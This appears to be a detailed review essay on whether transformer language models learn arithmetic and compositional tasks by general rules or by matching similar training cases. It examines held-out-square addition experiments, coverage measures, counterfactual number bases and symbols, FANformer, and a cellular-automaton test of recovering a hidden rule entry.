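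Small transformers can also do modular addition without columns, by placing each number at an angle on a circle and adding the angles. Hu and colleagues tested five networks in a setting where earlier researchers had found this method, with modulus 59 and a square of side 16. The square removed 289 of the 3,481 pairs, but every number still occurred with at least 42 partners in each position. Holes still appeared, although the same kind of network reached 100% accuracy when trained on a random 80% of the pairs. Missing column steps cannot explain these holes, so the networks must either have failed to learn the angle method or have learned it too imprecisely to use it inside the square.

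### Can a model work out a missing step?

A person who had never practised 4 + 4 + 1 would add 4 and 4 to get 8, then add 1. Both of these steps occur in the units column of the training sums. If the unit rules are sums of two digits rather than complete column steps, the training data contain everything a learner needs. This is probably the best defence of the case-based reading of the triangles, because the training data included both parts of the missing step and the model did not combine them.

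Other experiments suggest that transformers can sometimes fill such gaps. *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023) trained small GPT models on three-digit sums in which one column never contained a 5, then tested them on sums with a 5 in that column. The models wrote their answers either in the usual order or in reverse, starting with the units digit.

| Column without a 5 in training | Accuracy, usual order | Accuracy, reversed order |
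|---|---|---|
| Units | 76.7% | 66.0% |
| Tens | 78.5% | 94.2% |
| Hundreds | 83.5% | 85.5% |

When no examples were excluded, accuracy on sums with a 5 in a given column was 88% to 92% in the usual order and nearly 100% in reverse. The models therefore transferred much, but not all, of what they had learned about 5s from one column to another. Filling the gaps in the scratchpad experiment is harder, because 4 + 4 + 1 doesn't occur in any column and the model has to derive it. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* describes a transformer that recovered a withheld entry of a rule from its indirect effects.

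A different network may also make better use of the same data. In *FANformer*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2025) added sine and cosine functions to a transformer's attention layers, which combine information from different tokens. They report that this reduced the holes found by Hu and colleagues. If the modified network can answer inside the square, the remaining examples must contain useful information about the missing ones. That supports the view that the ordinary transformer failed to use that information, although better answers alone don't show that the new network follows a rule.

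### Matching parts of a calculation

The idea that transformers reuse pieces of calculations predates the square experiments. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) represented each problem as a computation graph. Its nodes are the input digits, the intermediate results and the answer, and its edges show which results go into each operation. In 7 × 49, for instance, 7 × 9 gives a 3 to write down and a 6 to carry, and the 6 is added to 7 × 4.

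They proposed that a transformer matches parts of this graph to parts it has seen in training, instead of learning a procedure that works for any graph. To test this, they took each result in the model's written working, along with everything that went into it, and counted how often the same piece occurred in the training data. Pieces from problems the model solved were significantly more common in the training data than pieces from problems it failed. This held for multiplication and for a puzzle in which the model had to choose non-adjacent numbers from a list to get the highest total.

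The evidence is a correlation, and common pieces may simply belong to easier problems, a weakness that Leave-Square-Out was meant to avoid.

Dziri and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It was nearly perfect on new problems of the sizes it had trained on and failed on larger ones. But a model that follows the right procedure will also fail on long problems if it makes occasional mistakes. With an independent 1% chance of error at each step, it would complete 100 steps correctly only 37% of the time. Dziri and colleagues prove a general result of this kind, which applies to both rule-based and case-based models.

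Their analysis of errors is more informative. When models multiplied four-digit by two-digit numbers, 82.3% of the correct final answers came with at least one mistake in the working. The models must have obtained many of those answers in some other way, perhaps from memory. The models date from 2023, so their scores are mainly of historical interest, but checking whether the answer follows from the working is still a useful test.

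In scratchpad addition, GPT-2 recombined smaller pieces than those Dziri and colleagues counted. They included the units digits in the piece behind the tens digit of a sum, because the carry depends on them. For a two-digit sum, that piece is practically the whole problem. GPT-2 instead combined a units step from some training sums with a tens step from others. A model comes closer to using unit rules as the pieces it can recombine get smaller.

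### A definition of coverage

Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, turned the idea into a definition that can be checked before training. They study tasks such as

$$f(x_1, x_2, x_3) = f_2(f_1(x_1, x_2), x_3)$$

where the first two inputs determine an intermediate result, and this result and the third input determine the answer. They call this a two-hop task. A family question has the same form:

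| Question | Answer | In training? |
|---|---|---|
| Where was Anna's mother born? | Rome | Yes |
| Where was Carl's aunt born? | Rome | Yes |
| What is Anna's mother's job? | Baker | Yes |
| What is Carl's aunt's job? | Baker | No |

Anna's mother and Carl's aunt are the same woman, but the learner sees only questions and answers. It can notice that "Anna's mother" and "Carl's aunt" led to the same answer in the one context they share. If it treats the two phrases as interchangeable, it can answer the last question by swapping one for the other.

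Two fragments are functionally k-equivalent if they share at least k contexts in the training data and lead to the same answer in every shared context. Here k is 1. A larger k gives stronger evidence of equivalence, since two women can both come from Rome without being the same person.

The substitution graph has a node for every possible input. An edge joins two inputs if swapping equivalent fragments turns one into the other. The k-coverage of a training set is the set of all inputs reachable from a training example by any number of these swaps. In the family example, the question about Carl's aunt's job is one swap away from a training question when k is 1. When k is 2, the question is outside coverage until the learner has seen a second context that both fragments share.

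Chang and colleagues trained GPT-2 from random weights on two-hop tasks with 50 different tokens. They filled in the tables for $f_1$ and $f_2$ at random, so the tasks had no regularities such as a + b = b + a that a model could use instead of swaps. With 5,000 training examples, every test item made of familiar steps was in 1-coverage, but a single shared context wasn't enough in practice. In a model trained on 10,000 examples, accuracy rose earlier and higher on items that stayed in coverage at larger values of k. Items with little support improved slowly, even over 50,000 epochs.

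On items that contained a step never used in training, accuracy stayed at chance, about one in 50. This is weak evidence about the limits of transformers, because the other entries in a random table contain no information about a missing one, so no learner could do better. Addition is different, since a learner can work out 4 + 4 + 1 from smaller sums.

### How much data substitution needs

Chang and colleagues also proved how much data a learner needs if it generalizes only by substitution. Suppose there are n tokens, and thus n³ possible inputs. About n pairs $(x_1, x_2)$ lead to each intermediate result. If each input is in the training set with probability p, two such pairs share about np² contexts, and the chance that they share at least k is roughly (np²)ᵏ when this number is small. Each pair has about n possible partners, so for every pair to have a link, n(np²)ᵏ must be at least about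 1. Solving for p and multiplying by n³ gives the required number of examples, leaving out logarithmic factors:

$$N \approx n^{\,2.5 - 0.5/k}$$

The exponent is 2 for k = 1 and 2.25 for k = 2, and approaches 2.5 as k grows. At an exponent of 2.25, the learner needs almost five times as much data when the number of tokens doubles.

The exponents measured for GPT-2 were 2.13 with 68 million weights, 2.26 with 96 million and 2.28 with 1.5 billion. All three lie in the predicted range, but the measurements are too imprecise to identify a particular k. The researchers varied n only from 50 to 200 and located each data requirement to within 25%, which could shift an exponent by up to 0.2, and the predicted range is only 0.5 wide. The measurements show more clearly that the data requirement did not grow more slowly when the model had more than 20 times as many weights.

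Models have trouble with some tasks even when the data include almost every combination. In one of these tasks, $x_2$ affects the answer both directly and through the intermediate result, which Chang and colleagues call path ambiguity. It is as if the answer to a question about the woman's job depended on whether she had been introduced as a mother or as an aunt. "Anna's mother" and "Carl's aunt" would then no longer be interchangeable, even though they refer to the same person.

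GPT-2 did not fully generalize on this task even when trained on 50,000 of the roughly 61,000 possible combinations of familiar steps, and the largest model did no better. After 36,000 epochs, a model reached 96%, but it had formed separate internal representations of the same intermediate result for different values of $x_2$. Training the model to write out the intermediate result reduced how much data it needed but did not solve the problem. On a task with three steps in a row, writing out the steps lowered the exponent from 2.58 to 1.76.

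Coverage is harder to apply to addition. If each number counts as one unit, no two numbers are equivalent, because 41 and 42 give different sums with every partner. Coverage then includes only the training sums, yet GPT-2 answered every test sum on the random split. It must have used something other than swaps between equivalent numbers, such as the regular spacing of the numbers.

If each digit counts as a unit, coverage extends into the middle of the square. A learner can swap 47 + 48 for 40 + 55 because training sums such as 17 + 48 and 10 + 55 show that this swap keeps the total the same. Sums like 40 + 15 and 36 + 19 then let it swap 40 + 55 for 36 + 59, which is in the training set. A sum is covered if such a chain of swaps exists, but a model may still fail to find the chain.

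### Generalizing without substitution

Chang and colleagues describe two further ways to generalize. A learner can use a general property of a function, such as the fact that order doesn't matter in addition. It can also apply an operation learned in one place to another, which they call shared-operator generalization. GPT-2 did this when it answered 42 + 43 by applying 4 + 4, learned in the units column, to the tens column. Their list is preliminary, and they expect real tasks to mix all three.

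The design of the network can encourage this kind of reuse. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) studied transformers that run the same layers repeatedly instead of running each layer once. These networks could combine facts that had not appeared in any combination during training. With more repetitions at test time, they also handled longer chains of facts than they had trained on, although too many repetitions made their predictions worse.

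The format of the training data can have a similar effect. Earlier transformers could answer some two-hop questions when the first fact had never been part of a combination in training, but they failed when the second fact had never been part of one. When *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) presented individual facts in the position where the model normally processes the second step, the model could use such facts in that step too. A model can therefore learn a fact and still be unable to use it in a calculation if it learned the fact only in the wrong position.

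### New sequences of familiar functions

Chang and colleagues kept the task the same and changed only the inputs. Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, examined how models handle new sequences of operations. Each of their problems names several functions, such as sorting a string of letters or picking out its vowels, and the model has to apply them in order. Some models learned to give only the final output, and others to write out every intermediate result.

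Different sequences of functions can produce the same result for every input. For example, sorting a string and then taking its most common letter gives the same result as taking that letter directly. Pruthi and colleagues call this composition equivalence. Models that answered directly relied on it heavily. When every function was a random one-to-one replacement of letters, so that no two sequences were equivalent, these models scored zero on new sequences, while models that wrote out the steps were almost perfect.

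In a second dataset, with ordinary string functions, direct models scored 4% when no test sequence had an equivalent in training and 70% when all did. This is case-based reasoning in the sense of Hu and colleagues, except that the similar cases are sequences with similar effects rather than nearby numbers. But two sequences counted as equivalent if their outputs agreed on just 1% of the inputs. When Pruthi and colleagues raised the threshold to 95%, direct models scored 84% on the split with no shared equivalents. The direct models could therefore answer many sequences with no near-exact match in training, as long as some training sequences partly agreed with them.

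Llama 3-8B, a larger pretrained model with 8 billion weights, showed a similar pattern when predicting the output of short programs. Fine-tuning helped much more when the training data included other programs for the same function, even after the researchers replaced the function names with random strings. But they could not control the structure of these programs, so other similarities may have contributed.

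Their second measure, module coverage, compares how often each function occurs in each position in training and in the test. For sequences of length k, the difference is

$$D_{\text{pos}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_{\text{test}}(T_i)\,\|\,P_{\text{train}}(T_i)\big)$$

where $T_i$ is the function in position i. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}$, is zero if the two distributions match and grows as functions that are common in the test become rarer in training. Accuracy fell steadily as this difference increased, both for direct models and for those that wrote out the steps.

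A similar measure covers pairs of neighbouring functions. With the random letter replacements, models performed well when the frequency of each pair changed, unless some pairs were absent from training. Leave-Square-Out creates the same kind of gap in addition problems, where every digit still occurs in the tens column of both numbers but some pairs of digits never occur there together.

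## Model size, pretraining and the way numbers are written

GPT-2 is a small model, so the hole in its accuracy might only be a limitation of small models. Hu and colleagues tested this by repeating Leave-Square-Out on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama-2-7B, which has more than 50 times as many weights as GPT-2. Both models' pretraining data would have included plenty of ordinary addition, so they used addition in base 9. The two models date from 2023 or earlier and are now of historical interest, but the dispute over how to interpret their results still matters for any large pretrained model.

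| Model | Range of both numbers | Side of the square | Accuracy in the square | Accuracy on a random split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, from random weights | 0 to 99 | 20 | 30.2% | 92% |
| Llama-2-7B, from random weights | 0 to 699 | 140 | large hole | 100% |
| GPT-3.5, fine-tuned | 0 to 699 | 300 | 97.5% | 99.98% |

### Llama-2 without its pretraining

The researchers first trained Llama-2-7B from random weights, so that pretraining could not help. On the small grid it answered 30.2% of the removed pairs correctly. The control was imperfect, because accuracy on a random split stayed at 92% even after 500 epochs. The network had over 700,000 weights for every training sum, so it had probably overfitted, meaning that what it learned from those sums did not always carry over to new ones.

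Even so, missing column steps explain little of the large gap between 92% and 30.2%. In base 9, they affect only 18% of the removed pairs, but the network failed on 70%.

For a cleaner control, the researchers extended the range of both numbers to 699 and enlarged the square to a side of 140. The network now scored 100% on a random split but still failed on much of the square. The errors depended on the digits, and it usually went wrong when both numbers had a 4 in the hundreds place in base 9. It correctly gave 788 for 400 + 388, but answered 500 instead of 800 for 400 + 400. For 400 + 401, 400 + 402 and 400 + 403, it answered 501, 502 and 503.

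The largest digit in base 9 is 8, so 400 comes directly after 388. Hu and colleagues suggest that the network relied on the two numbers being close but took them to be 12 apart, as they would be in base 10. This doesn't explain the network's wrong answer, because adding 12 to 788 in base 10 gives 800, which is the correct answer. The network had also started from random weights, so it had no experience of base 10 that could have misled it.

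A missing column step fits the errors much better. The square runs from 280 to 420, or from 341 to 516 in base 9, so it contains every number with a 4 in the hundreds place, and no training sum has a 4 there in both numbers. The network gets 400 + 388 right but is off by 300 on 400 + 400. Both sums are inside the square, 44 and 45 steps from the nearest training sum, and one extra step can hardly explain that difference. But 400 + 388 needs 4 + 3 in the hundreds column, which appears in training sums such as 400 + 300, while 400 + 400 needs 4 + 4, which appears in none. In all four wrong answers, only the hundreds digit is wrong.

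The network therefore seems to have treated the columns separately and lacked one unit rule. If so, its errors should fill a block that has straight edges at 400 and 488 and contains a third of the square. Hu and colleagues did find a "highly structured pattern" when they plotted its accuracy in base-9 coordinates, but left the analysis for later work.

### Letters in place of digits

The researchers then fine-tuned the pretrained version of Llama-2-7B on base-9 addition. This time accuracy dropped along diagonal bands of pairs with similar sums, both inside and outside the square, and there was no clear hole. A lack of nearby training examples therefore can't be the general cause of the drops.

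Hu and colleagues accept that this result gives no evidence of case-based reasoning, but give several reasons not to call it rule-based. The model may have relied on examples other than the neighbours in the square. Its pretraining data may have contained base-9 sums, or given it a bias that suits base-9 addition. It also did worse on numbers longer than those it had trained on, with 91.9% accuracy at four digits, 74.1% at five and 51.5% at six.

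The scores on longer numbers give evidence both for and against rule-based reasoning. A reliable procedure would not lose accuracy so quickly. But the model still got more than nine out of ten four-digit sums right, even though shorter sums include no close neighbours of a four-digit sum. It can't have done this by adding in base 10, because that gives the correct base-9 answer only when no column adds up to nine or more, which is true of fewer than one in ten four-digit sums.

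To make it less likely that the model had already seen the test sums in pretraining, the researchers replaced the digits 0 to 8 with the letters A to I, so that 1 + 8 = 10 became B + I = BA. After fine-tuning on the new sums, the pretrained model had learned its training sums almost perfectly, but the hole came back. They conclude that pretraining had only given Llama-2 biases that suit certain tasks and notations, rather than a general ability to find rules in examples.

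The experiment is a good one because it changes only the symbols and keeps the arithmetic and the network the same. It supports the first half of that conclusion, since a model with a general ability to work out rules should have been able to add with letters. It is weaker evidence about how Llama-2 added digits. A column step has the same result in base 9 as in base 10 whenever the total is 8 or less, which covers 81 of the 162 possible steps, so pretraining could have supplied many of the facts that the square removed. Pretraining would not have taught the model what F + F is, so a model that adds column by column could do well with digits and still fail inside the square with letters.

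Tokenization is another possible cause. Llama-2's tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, but it may keep a pair of letters such as BA as one token, which would hide the columns. Models tokenize even ordinary numbers differently. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that explain what happens inside networks, reports that GPT-2 and a newer Llama model write numeric answers as single tokens, while Qwen and Gemma write them digit by digit. Hu and colleagues mention tokenization but did not control for it. Putting a space between the letters would be a simple check.

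### GPT-3.5 and a far larger square

For GPT-3.5, the researchers removed the 90,601 pairs in which both numbers were between 200 and 500, or 18.5% of the grid. The centre of the removed square was 151 steps from the nearest training sum. GPT-2 had failed at a distance of 11 steps. After one training pass through the remaining sums, GPT-3.5 correctly answered 97.5% of a sample of the removed pairs.

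The errors were concentrated in a small area of the square. Hu and colleagues argue that this "exactly implies case-based reasoning", because the model could answer perfectly there only if it had trained on examples from the square. They suggest that stronger models can use more distant cases, so they still have cases to draw on for most pairs in the square.

However, 97.5% accuracy in such a large gap looks more like the result of a general procedure that fails in some cases. In base 9, the square contains every number with a 3, 4 or 5 in the hundreds place. In about 65% of the removed pairs, both numbers have one of these digits in the hundreds place, a combination that never occurs in the training sums. Even if every error fell among those pairs, GPT-3.5 would still have answered about 96% of them correctly. It therefore filled in steps that were missing from its fine-tuning data, perhaps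 by reusing what it knew from the other columns or from base 10. Either way, it was applying facts about digits to sums that had no close neighbours in training.

GPT-3.5 is also unlikely to have memorized base-9 sums in pretraining, since a version of the model solved only 8.8% of three-digit sums in base 9 without fine-tuning or examples in the prompt.

The removal raised the error rate about a hundredfold, from 0.02% on the random split to 2.5%. A model that adds column by column but sometimes fails to fill in a missing step would make such errors, and so would a model that relies on distant cases. Sorting the errors by their hundreds digits could distinguish the two explanations. Errors from missing steps should stop abruptly where those digits change, while errors from distance should become steadily more common towards the middle.

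### What would count against the case-based hypothesis?

When accuracy collapsed inside the square, Hu and colleagues concluded that the models had relied on the neighbouring sums. When the pretrained Llama-2 did well there, they suggested that it might rely on other examples, and that GPT-3.5 might rely on more distant ones. Each suggestion is reasonable by itself, but if a different set of examples can be proposed whenever a model succeeds, no result can count against the case-based hypothesis.

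The problem lies partly in the definitions. If experimenters may remove any number of training examples, every learner counts as case-based, because a network trained on nothing cannot add. However many tests a model passes, it might still fail when other examples are removed, so these tests can show case-based reasoning but cannot fully establish rule-based reasoning.

Experimenters could fix this by saying in advance which examples count as similar and how many they will remove. Suppose D is the full training set, N is the set of k training examples most similar to a question x, and R is a set of k examples chosen at random. The dependence of the answer on similar cases is then

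$$\Delta_k(x) = \text{acc}(x \mid D \setminus R) - \text{acc}(x \mid D \setminus N)$$

where acc(x | S) is the accuracy on x of a model trained on S. The examples that remain must still be enough to teach the unit rules. If the model reasons from cases, the difference should be large even for small k. If it reasons from rules, the difference should stay near zero as k grows, and a result like that would count against the case-based hypothesis.

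The existing experiments only approximate this measure, because they remove a single square to test all the questions in it, and some also remove column steps, but they still allow a useful comparison. Compared with a random split, accuracy fell by 62 percentage points for the untrained Llama-2 with 441 pairs removed, and by 2.5 points for GPT-3.5 with 90,601 removed. This test suggests that GPT-3.5 was mostly rule-like at base-9 addition after fine-tuning, though another split might still make it fail.

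The appeal to biases has a similar weakness. Every learner needs biases to generalize, and a tendency to handle digits column by column would help a model find the rule for addition. The experiment with letters suggests that Llama-2's useful biases were tied to digits. This limits how widely it could apply what it knew, but doesn't show that its answers in digits depended on particular sums.

### Changing the notation instead of the training data

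Other researchers changed the notation without removing any training data, so their method also works on models that only the developer can retrain. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) took 11 tasks that models could do and created "counterfactual" versions by changing one of the usual assumptions. In one, a model had to run programs in a version of Python that counts list positions from one instead of zero. In another, it had to add two-digit numbers in base 8, 9, 11 or 16. They argued that a model with a general method should do about as well under the new conditions.

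A model might fail only because it had not understood the instructions. Wu and colleagues therefore added an easier question for each task, which they called a comprehension check. For arithmetic, they asked which number comes next in the given base. These are the accuracies for GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, when it worked through the sums step by step:

| Base | Comprehension check | Sums, no examples | Sums, 16 examples in the prompt |
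|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.0% | 60.2% | 99.9% |
| 9 | 90.0% | 38.6% | 88.4% |
| 10 | 100% | 98.2% | 99.9% |
| 11 | 91.0% | 56.5% | 86.9% |
| 16 | 100% | 74.0% | 88.7% |

GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, so familiarity evidently mattered more than closeness to base 10. Examples in the prompt closed much of the gap with base 10, which suggests that GPT-4 could often do the arithmetic once it had seen how. Improvement slowed as the number of examples approached 16, and Wu and colleagues doubted that more examples would close the gap entirely.

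Base-10 accuracy also fell more slowly as the numbers got longer, from 98.2% on two-digit sums to 83.4% on four-digit sums, compared with a fall from 38.6% to 14.6% in base 9. Wu and colleagues interpret this as a sign of memorization, because a memorized answer should not get much harder with length. But a model that used the same method in both bases and made more mistakes in base 9, the less familiar one, would also lose accuracy faster there. If each column in base 9 carried the same risk of error, a four-digit sum would be like two two-digit sums in a row, so the expected accuracy would be 38.6% squared, or 14.9%, which is close to the observed 14.6%.

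These tests measure whether a skill transfers to another notation, while Leave-Square-Out measures whether an answer depends on particular examples. A model could pass one and fail the other. For example, a model that adds perfectly column by column in base 10 has learned results that are wrong for half of the column steps in base 9, so it may fail there even if it has not memorized any whole sums. Wu and colleagues also concede that the new tasks may be slightly harder, since sums in base 9 have more digits on average. They place reasoning and reciting on a continuum, so a model can do some of both.

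*On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) reuses arithmetic in the same bases. Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*, kept base 10 but replaced each digit with an arbitrary symbol, such as Y for 7. They tested 12 models on sums of whole numbers with up to 20 digits:

| Model | Accuracy with digits | Accuracy with symbols |
|---|---|---|
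| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.8% | 7.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.9% | 16.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 94.9% | 14.2% |
| GPT-4o | 93.4% | 9.6% |

Yan and colleagues conclude that the models matched patterns and had not learned the rule of addition. But the test combines addition with translation, so translation errors could explain part of the large drop. Two 12-digit numbers contain 24 symbols. A model that misread one symbol in ten but added perfectly would read all 24 correctly, and so reach the right answer, only about 8% of the time. Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model, scored 0.57% on the mapping itself, so it probably failed at translation before it reached the addition. Wu and colleagues used their comprehension check to detect this kind of failure.

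Fine-tuning gives better evidence that what the models learned was tied to notation. Training Qwen2.5-7B on sums written in digits raised its accuracy on digits from 83% to 97% but lowered its accuracy on symbols from 0.58% to zero. Training it on sums written in symbols raised its accuracy on symbols to 30.7% but lowered its accuracy on digits to zero.

Models trained to write out long reasoning lost less accuracy when symbols replaced the digits. Yan and colleagues had another language model judge whether each solution added the digits in each position correctly. An 8-billion-weight Llama model scored 20.4% with digits and 0.1% with symbols. A version trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 scored 45.5% with digits and 39.6% with symbols. Training can therefore make the drop much smaller, which means it is not a fixed property of the transformer.

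Models trained to reason can have a different problem with unfamiliar symbols. In *Semantic Deception*, De Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues (2025) replaced digits and operators with ordinary words. In one prompt, the words that stood for "34825 + 6071 =" formed a request to name the capital of France in one word. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 always treated the prompt as addition. Only the two reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, sometimes answered the question about France or confused the two tasks, and o1 did so only when the words formed a request. The experiment used only five different sums for each kind of wording. A model that answers "Paris" has chosen the wrong task, so its error is not evidence about how it adds.

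None of these tests used a model from 2026, and nobody seems to have repeated them on one, so the scores don't measure what current models can do.

### Building periodic functions into the network

If biases decide whether a model has a hole, changing the network should change the hole. Dong and colleagues tested this with FANformer, their transformer with sine and cosine functions in its attention layers. An attention layer normally applies linear transformations to its input X. FANformer first computes

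$$X_F = \left[\cos(W_p X)\ \|\ \sin(W_p X)\ \|\ (W_{\bar p} X + B_{\bar p})\right]$$

and uses the result in place of X. The weights W and B are learned, and the double bars join the three parts into one list. Sine and cosine repeat at regular intervals, so the network can easily represent things that do the same, such as the last digit of a number as one counts upwards.

The researchers compared FANformer-1B with OLMo-1B, the ordinary transformer they had based it on. Both models have 1.1 billion weights. They fine-tuned each for 500 epochs on modular addition and on the linear regression task, leaving the same 441-pair squares out of the training data as in the original experiment. Both models reached nearly 100% accuracy on their training pairs. OLMo-1B's accuracy fell almost to zero in the middle of the square on both tasks, while FANformer-1B showed no obvious drop in accuracy there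 on either.

OLMo's result shows that pretraining and a larger size do not always remove the hole. OLMo had about nine times as many weights as GPT-2 and had trained on two trillion tokens of text. FANformer had trained on half as many tokens from the same collection, so more data can't explain its advantage over OLMo.

Dong and colleagues conclude that FANformer has a stronger tendency to learn underlying rules. The result on linear regression is weak evidence for this, because averaging would also fill that square. Success on modular addition, where averaging fails, is stronger evidence, but sine and cosine suit that task best because its answers repeat in a cycle. Hu and colleagues were unwilling to call the pretrained Llama-2 rule-based because its success might have come from a bias that suited the task, and by that standard FANformer should not be called rule-based either. It would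 be useful to test FANformer on ordinary addition, which Dong and colleagues did not include.

Their experiment appears to be the latest published repetition of Leave-Square-Out on a pretrained language model, and no one seems to have run the test on a leading model from 2026. Leaving a square out of the fine-tuning data would not properly repeat the test on such a model, because its pretraining data would almost certainly contain the left-out sums.

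## Tests in which similar examples give the wrong answer

When a model succeeds after some training examples have been removed, it may have relied on other examples. To rule this out, an experimenter can hold out a case whose most similar training examples all have the opposite answer, so that a model relying on them will get it wrong. The psychologists Conaway and Kurtz used the same idea with people in *A Dissociation between Categorization and Similarity to Exemplars*. They taught people categories with this kind of structure to challenge the assumption that people put a new item in the category of the closest known examples.

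### Three-bit parity with 111 held out

The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the string contains an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. For two bits, this is the operation XOR. Changing any single bit changes the parity, so a string's closest neighbours always have the opposite answer. Suppose a learner has seen every three-bit string except 111, whose parity is 1:

| Bits that differ from 111 | Training strings | Parity |
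|---|---|---|
| 1 | 011, 101, 110 | 0 |
| 2 | 001, 010, 100 | 1 |
| 3 | 000 | 0 |

If the learner takes a vote among the three nearest strings, all three vote for 0. With the five nearest, 0 wins by three votes to two, and with all seven it wins by four to three. Giving closer strings more weight doesn't help. If a string that differs in d bits has a vote of weight w(d), the lead of the correct answer is

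$$-3w(1) + 3w(2) - w(3)$$

which can't be positive as long as closer strings count at least as much as distant ones.

*Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* proves similar results for strings of any length n. If the weight of a vote shrinks by a factor r with each differing bit, the correct answer's lead is (1 − r)ⁿ − 1. This is negative whenever 0 < r ≤ 1, so the wrong answer wins. The result covers the most common kernel methods, which predict from a weighted similarity to the training examples. Decision trees also fail. For example, if a tree groups the strings starting with 1, the training examples in that group are 100, 101 and 110, with answers 1, 0 and 0, so the tree answers 0 for 111 instead of 1.

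These proofs concern similarity between the strings as given. If someone described each string by whether it had an odd number of 1s, 111 would be grouped with 001 and 100, and its neighbours would give the right answer. The paper argues that constructing such a description requires already knowing the answer.

### A cellular automaton with a missing entry

The paper then tests whether a transformer can succeed where these methods fail. Its task is a cellular automaton, a row of cells that are each 0 or 1 and change in steps. A table with eight entries determines each cell's next value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. In the automaton called Rule 150, the next value is the parity of these three values.

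A small two-layer transformer was trained on 20,000 random rows of 101 cells to predict the four rows that follow each one. One entry of the rule table, such as the one for 111, was hidden. Wherever that pattern occurred, training ignored the network's prediction for the cell's next value, so the network never got direct feedback on that entry.

The seven visible entries cannot settle the eighth. They fit Rule 150, but they also fit Rule 22, in which a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of the three cells is 1. The two rules differ only in what follows 111. That difference, however, affects the next row but one:

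| | If 111 gives 1 (Rule 150) | If 111 gives 0 (Rule 22) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 0 1 1 1 0 0 | 0 0 1 1 1 0 0 |
| After one step | · 1 0 **1** 0 1 · | · 1 0 **0** 0 1 · |
| After two steps | · · 0 1 0 · · | · · 1 0 1 · · |

The dots are cells that depend on values outside the part of the row shown. The cell in bold is not scored in training, but all three cells in the last row are, and a network that gave 0 for 111 would get all three wrong. A program that treated the hidden cells as unknowns in a system of equations could not determine them from one predicted row. With two predicted rows, it had an average of about 31 equations for 12.5 unknowns and determined the hidden cells in every sample.

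The network can learn from these later errors only if training traces them back to the earlier prediction. The experiment compared three ways of training. In soft unrolling, the network's predicted probabilities, such as 0.7, become the input for the next step, so training can trace an error back through them. Hard unrolling first rounds the probabilities to 0 or 1, so training can trace errors back only approximately. In the third, the network predicts a single step and gets no signal about the hidden entry.

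### How often the network recovered the entry

A run counted as a success if the network was right on at least 70% of the cells where the hidden patterns occurred:

| Automaton | Entries hidden | Training | Successful runs | Mean accuracy on hidden entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 150 | 1 of 8 | Soft, 50 epochs | 8 of 80 | 10.6% |
| Rule 150, six entries that had always failed | 1 of 8 | Soft, 220 epochs | 47 of 60 | 71.5% |
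| Rule D | 8 of 32 | Soft, 50 epochs | 10 of 10 | 96.7% |
| Rule D | 8 of 32 | Hard | 1 of 10 | 65.5% |
| Rule D | 8 of 32 | One step only | 0 of 10 | 63.1% |

Rule D depends on five cells instead of three and mixes XOR with other operations, so the proofs against similarity do not cover it. Always guessing the most common output of its hidden entries would score 62.5%, so the network learned essentially nothing about them from single steps. Soft unrolling is not strictly necessary, since hard unrolling succeeded in 10 of 60 runs on another automaton, Rule 30, on entries where a vote of the three nearest neighbours would have been wrong.

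The figure of 47 out of 60 excludes 010 and 101, the two entries the network had sometimes recovered with short training, and combines very different results for the other six. With long training, the network recovered 001, 011, 100 and 110 in all 40 runs, but 000 in only three of ten and 111 in four of ten. Random guessing would get a missing bit right half the time, so the result for 111 is not impressive by itself, but guessing would almost never produce 40 successes in 40 runs.

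The timing also suggests that the network learned from later errors. For Rule 150, accuracy on the hidden entry stayed near zero until accuracy on the visible entries passed about 85%, then rose sharply. Before that point, the network made so many other mistakes that those caused by the hidden entry were hard to pick out. Hiding too many entries had a similar effect. All ten runs succeeded with 14 of Rule D's 32 entries hidden, but none did with 16 hidden.

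For two of the eight entries in Rule 150, some networks settled on what the paper calls "a consistent alternative rule". This can't have been Rule 22 applied step by step, because the later rows contradict it. Soft unrolling may have allowed a network to get the later rows right despite a wrong answer for the hidden cell. For example, the network could output 0.4 for a cell after 111, which counts as a 0 when its answer is scored, but treat that 0.4 as a 1 in the next step.

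To check what successful networks computed, the paper fitted a polynomial to the outputs of two networks with perfect accuracy. If L, C and R are the left, centre and right bits, parity is

$$L + C + R - 2LC - 2LR - 2CR + 4LCR$$

The fitted polynomials had large coefficients on the products, from −25.3 to +46.1, which is close to the ratio of −2 to 4 in the formula. This confirms that the networks computed parity but gives little evidence of how, because each polynomial is the network's truth table in another form. A polynomial with eight coefficients can match any eight outputs exactly.

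### Does the missing entry count as unseen?

The training data left out what follows 111 but included its effects. This doesn't make the test unfair, because those effects are the only evidence in the data that favours Rule 150 over Rule 22.

The indirect evidence affects what a success means, because training could adjust the network's answer for 111 until the later cells came out right. The network could therefore succeed without inferring the eighth entry from the parity pattern in the other seven. A plain table with eight adjustable entries and no representation of parity could learn the missing entry in the same way, since errors in the later rows would push its entry for 111 towards 1.

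The experiment therefore shows that a transformer can recover a missing unit rule from its effects, even when similar examples give the wrong answer. It is weaker evidence that a transformer can identify the pattern in a rule and extend it to a new case. The paper's description of the function as "entirely absent from its training data" is too strong.

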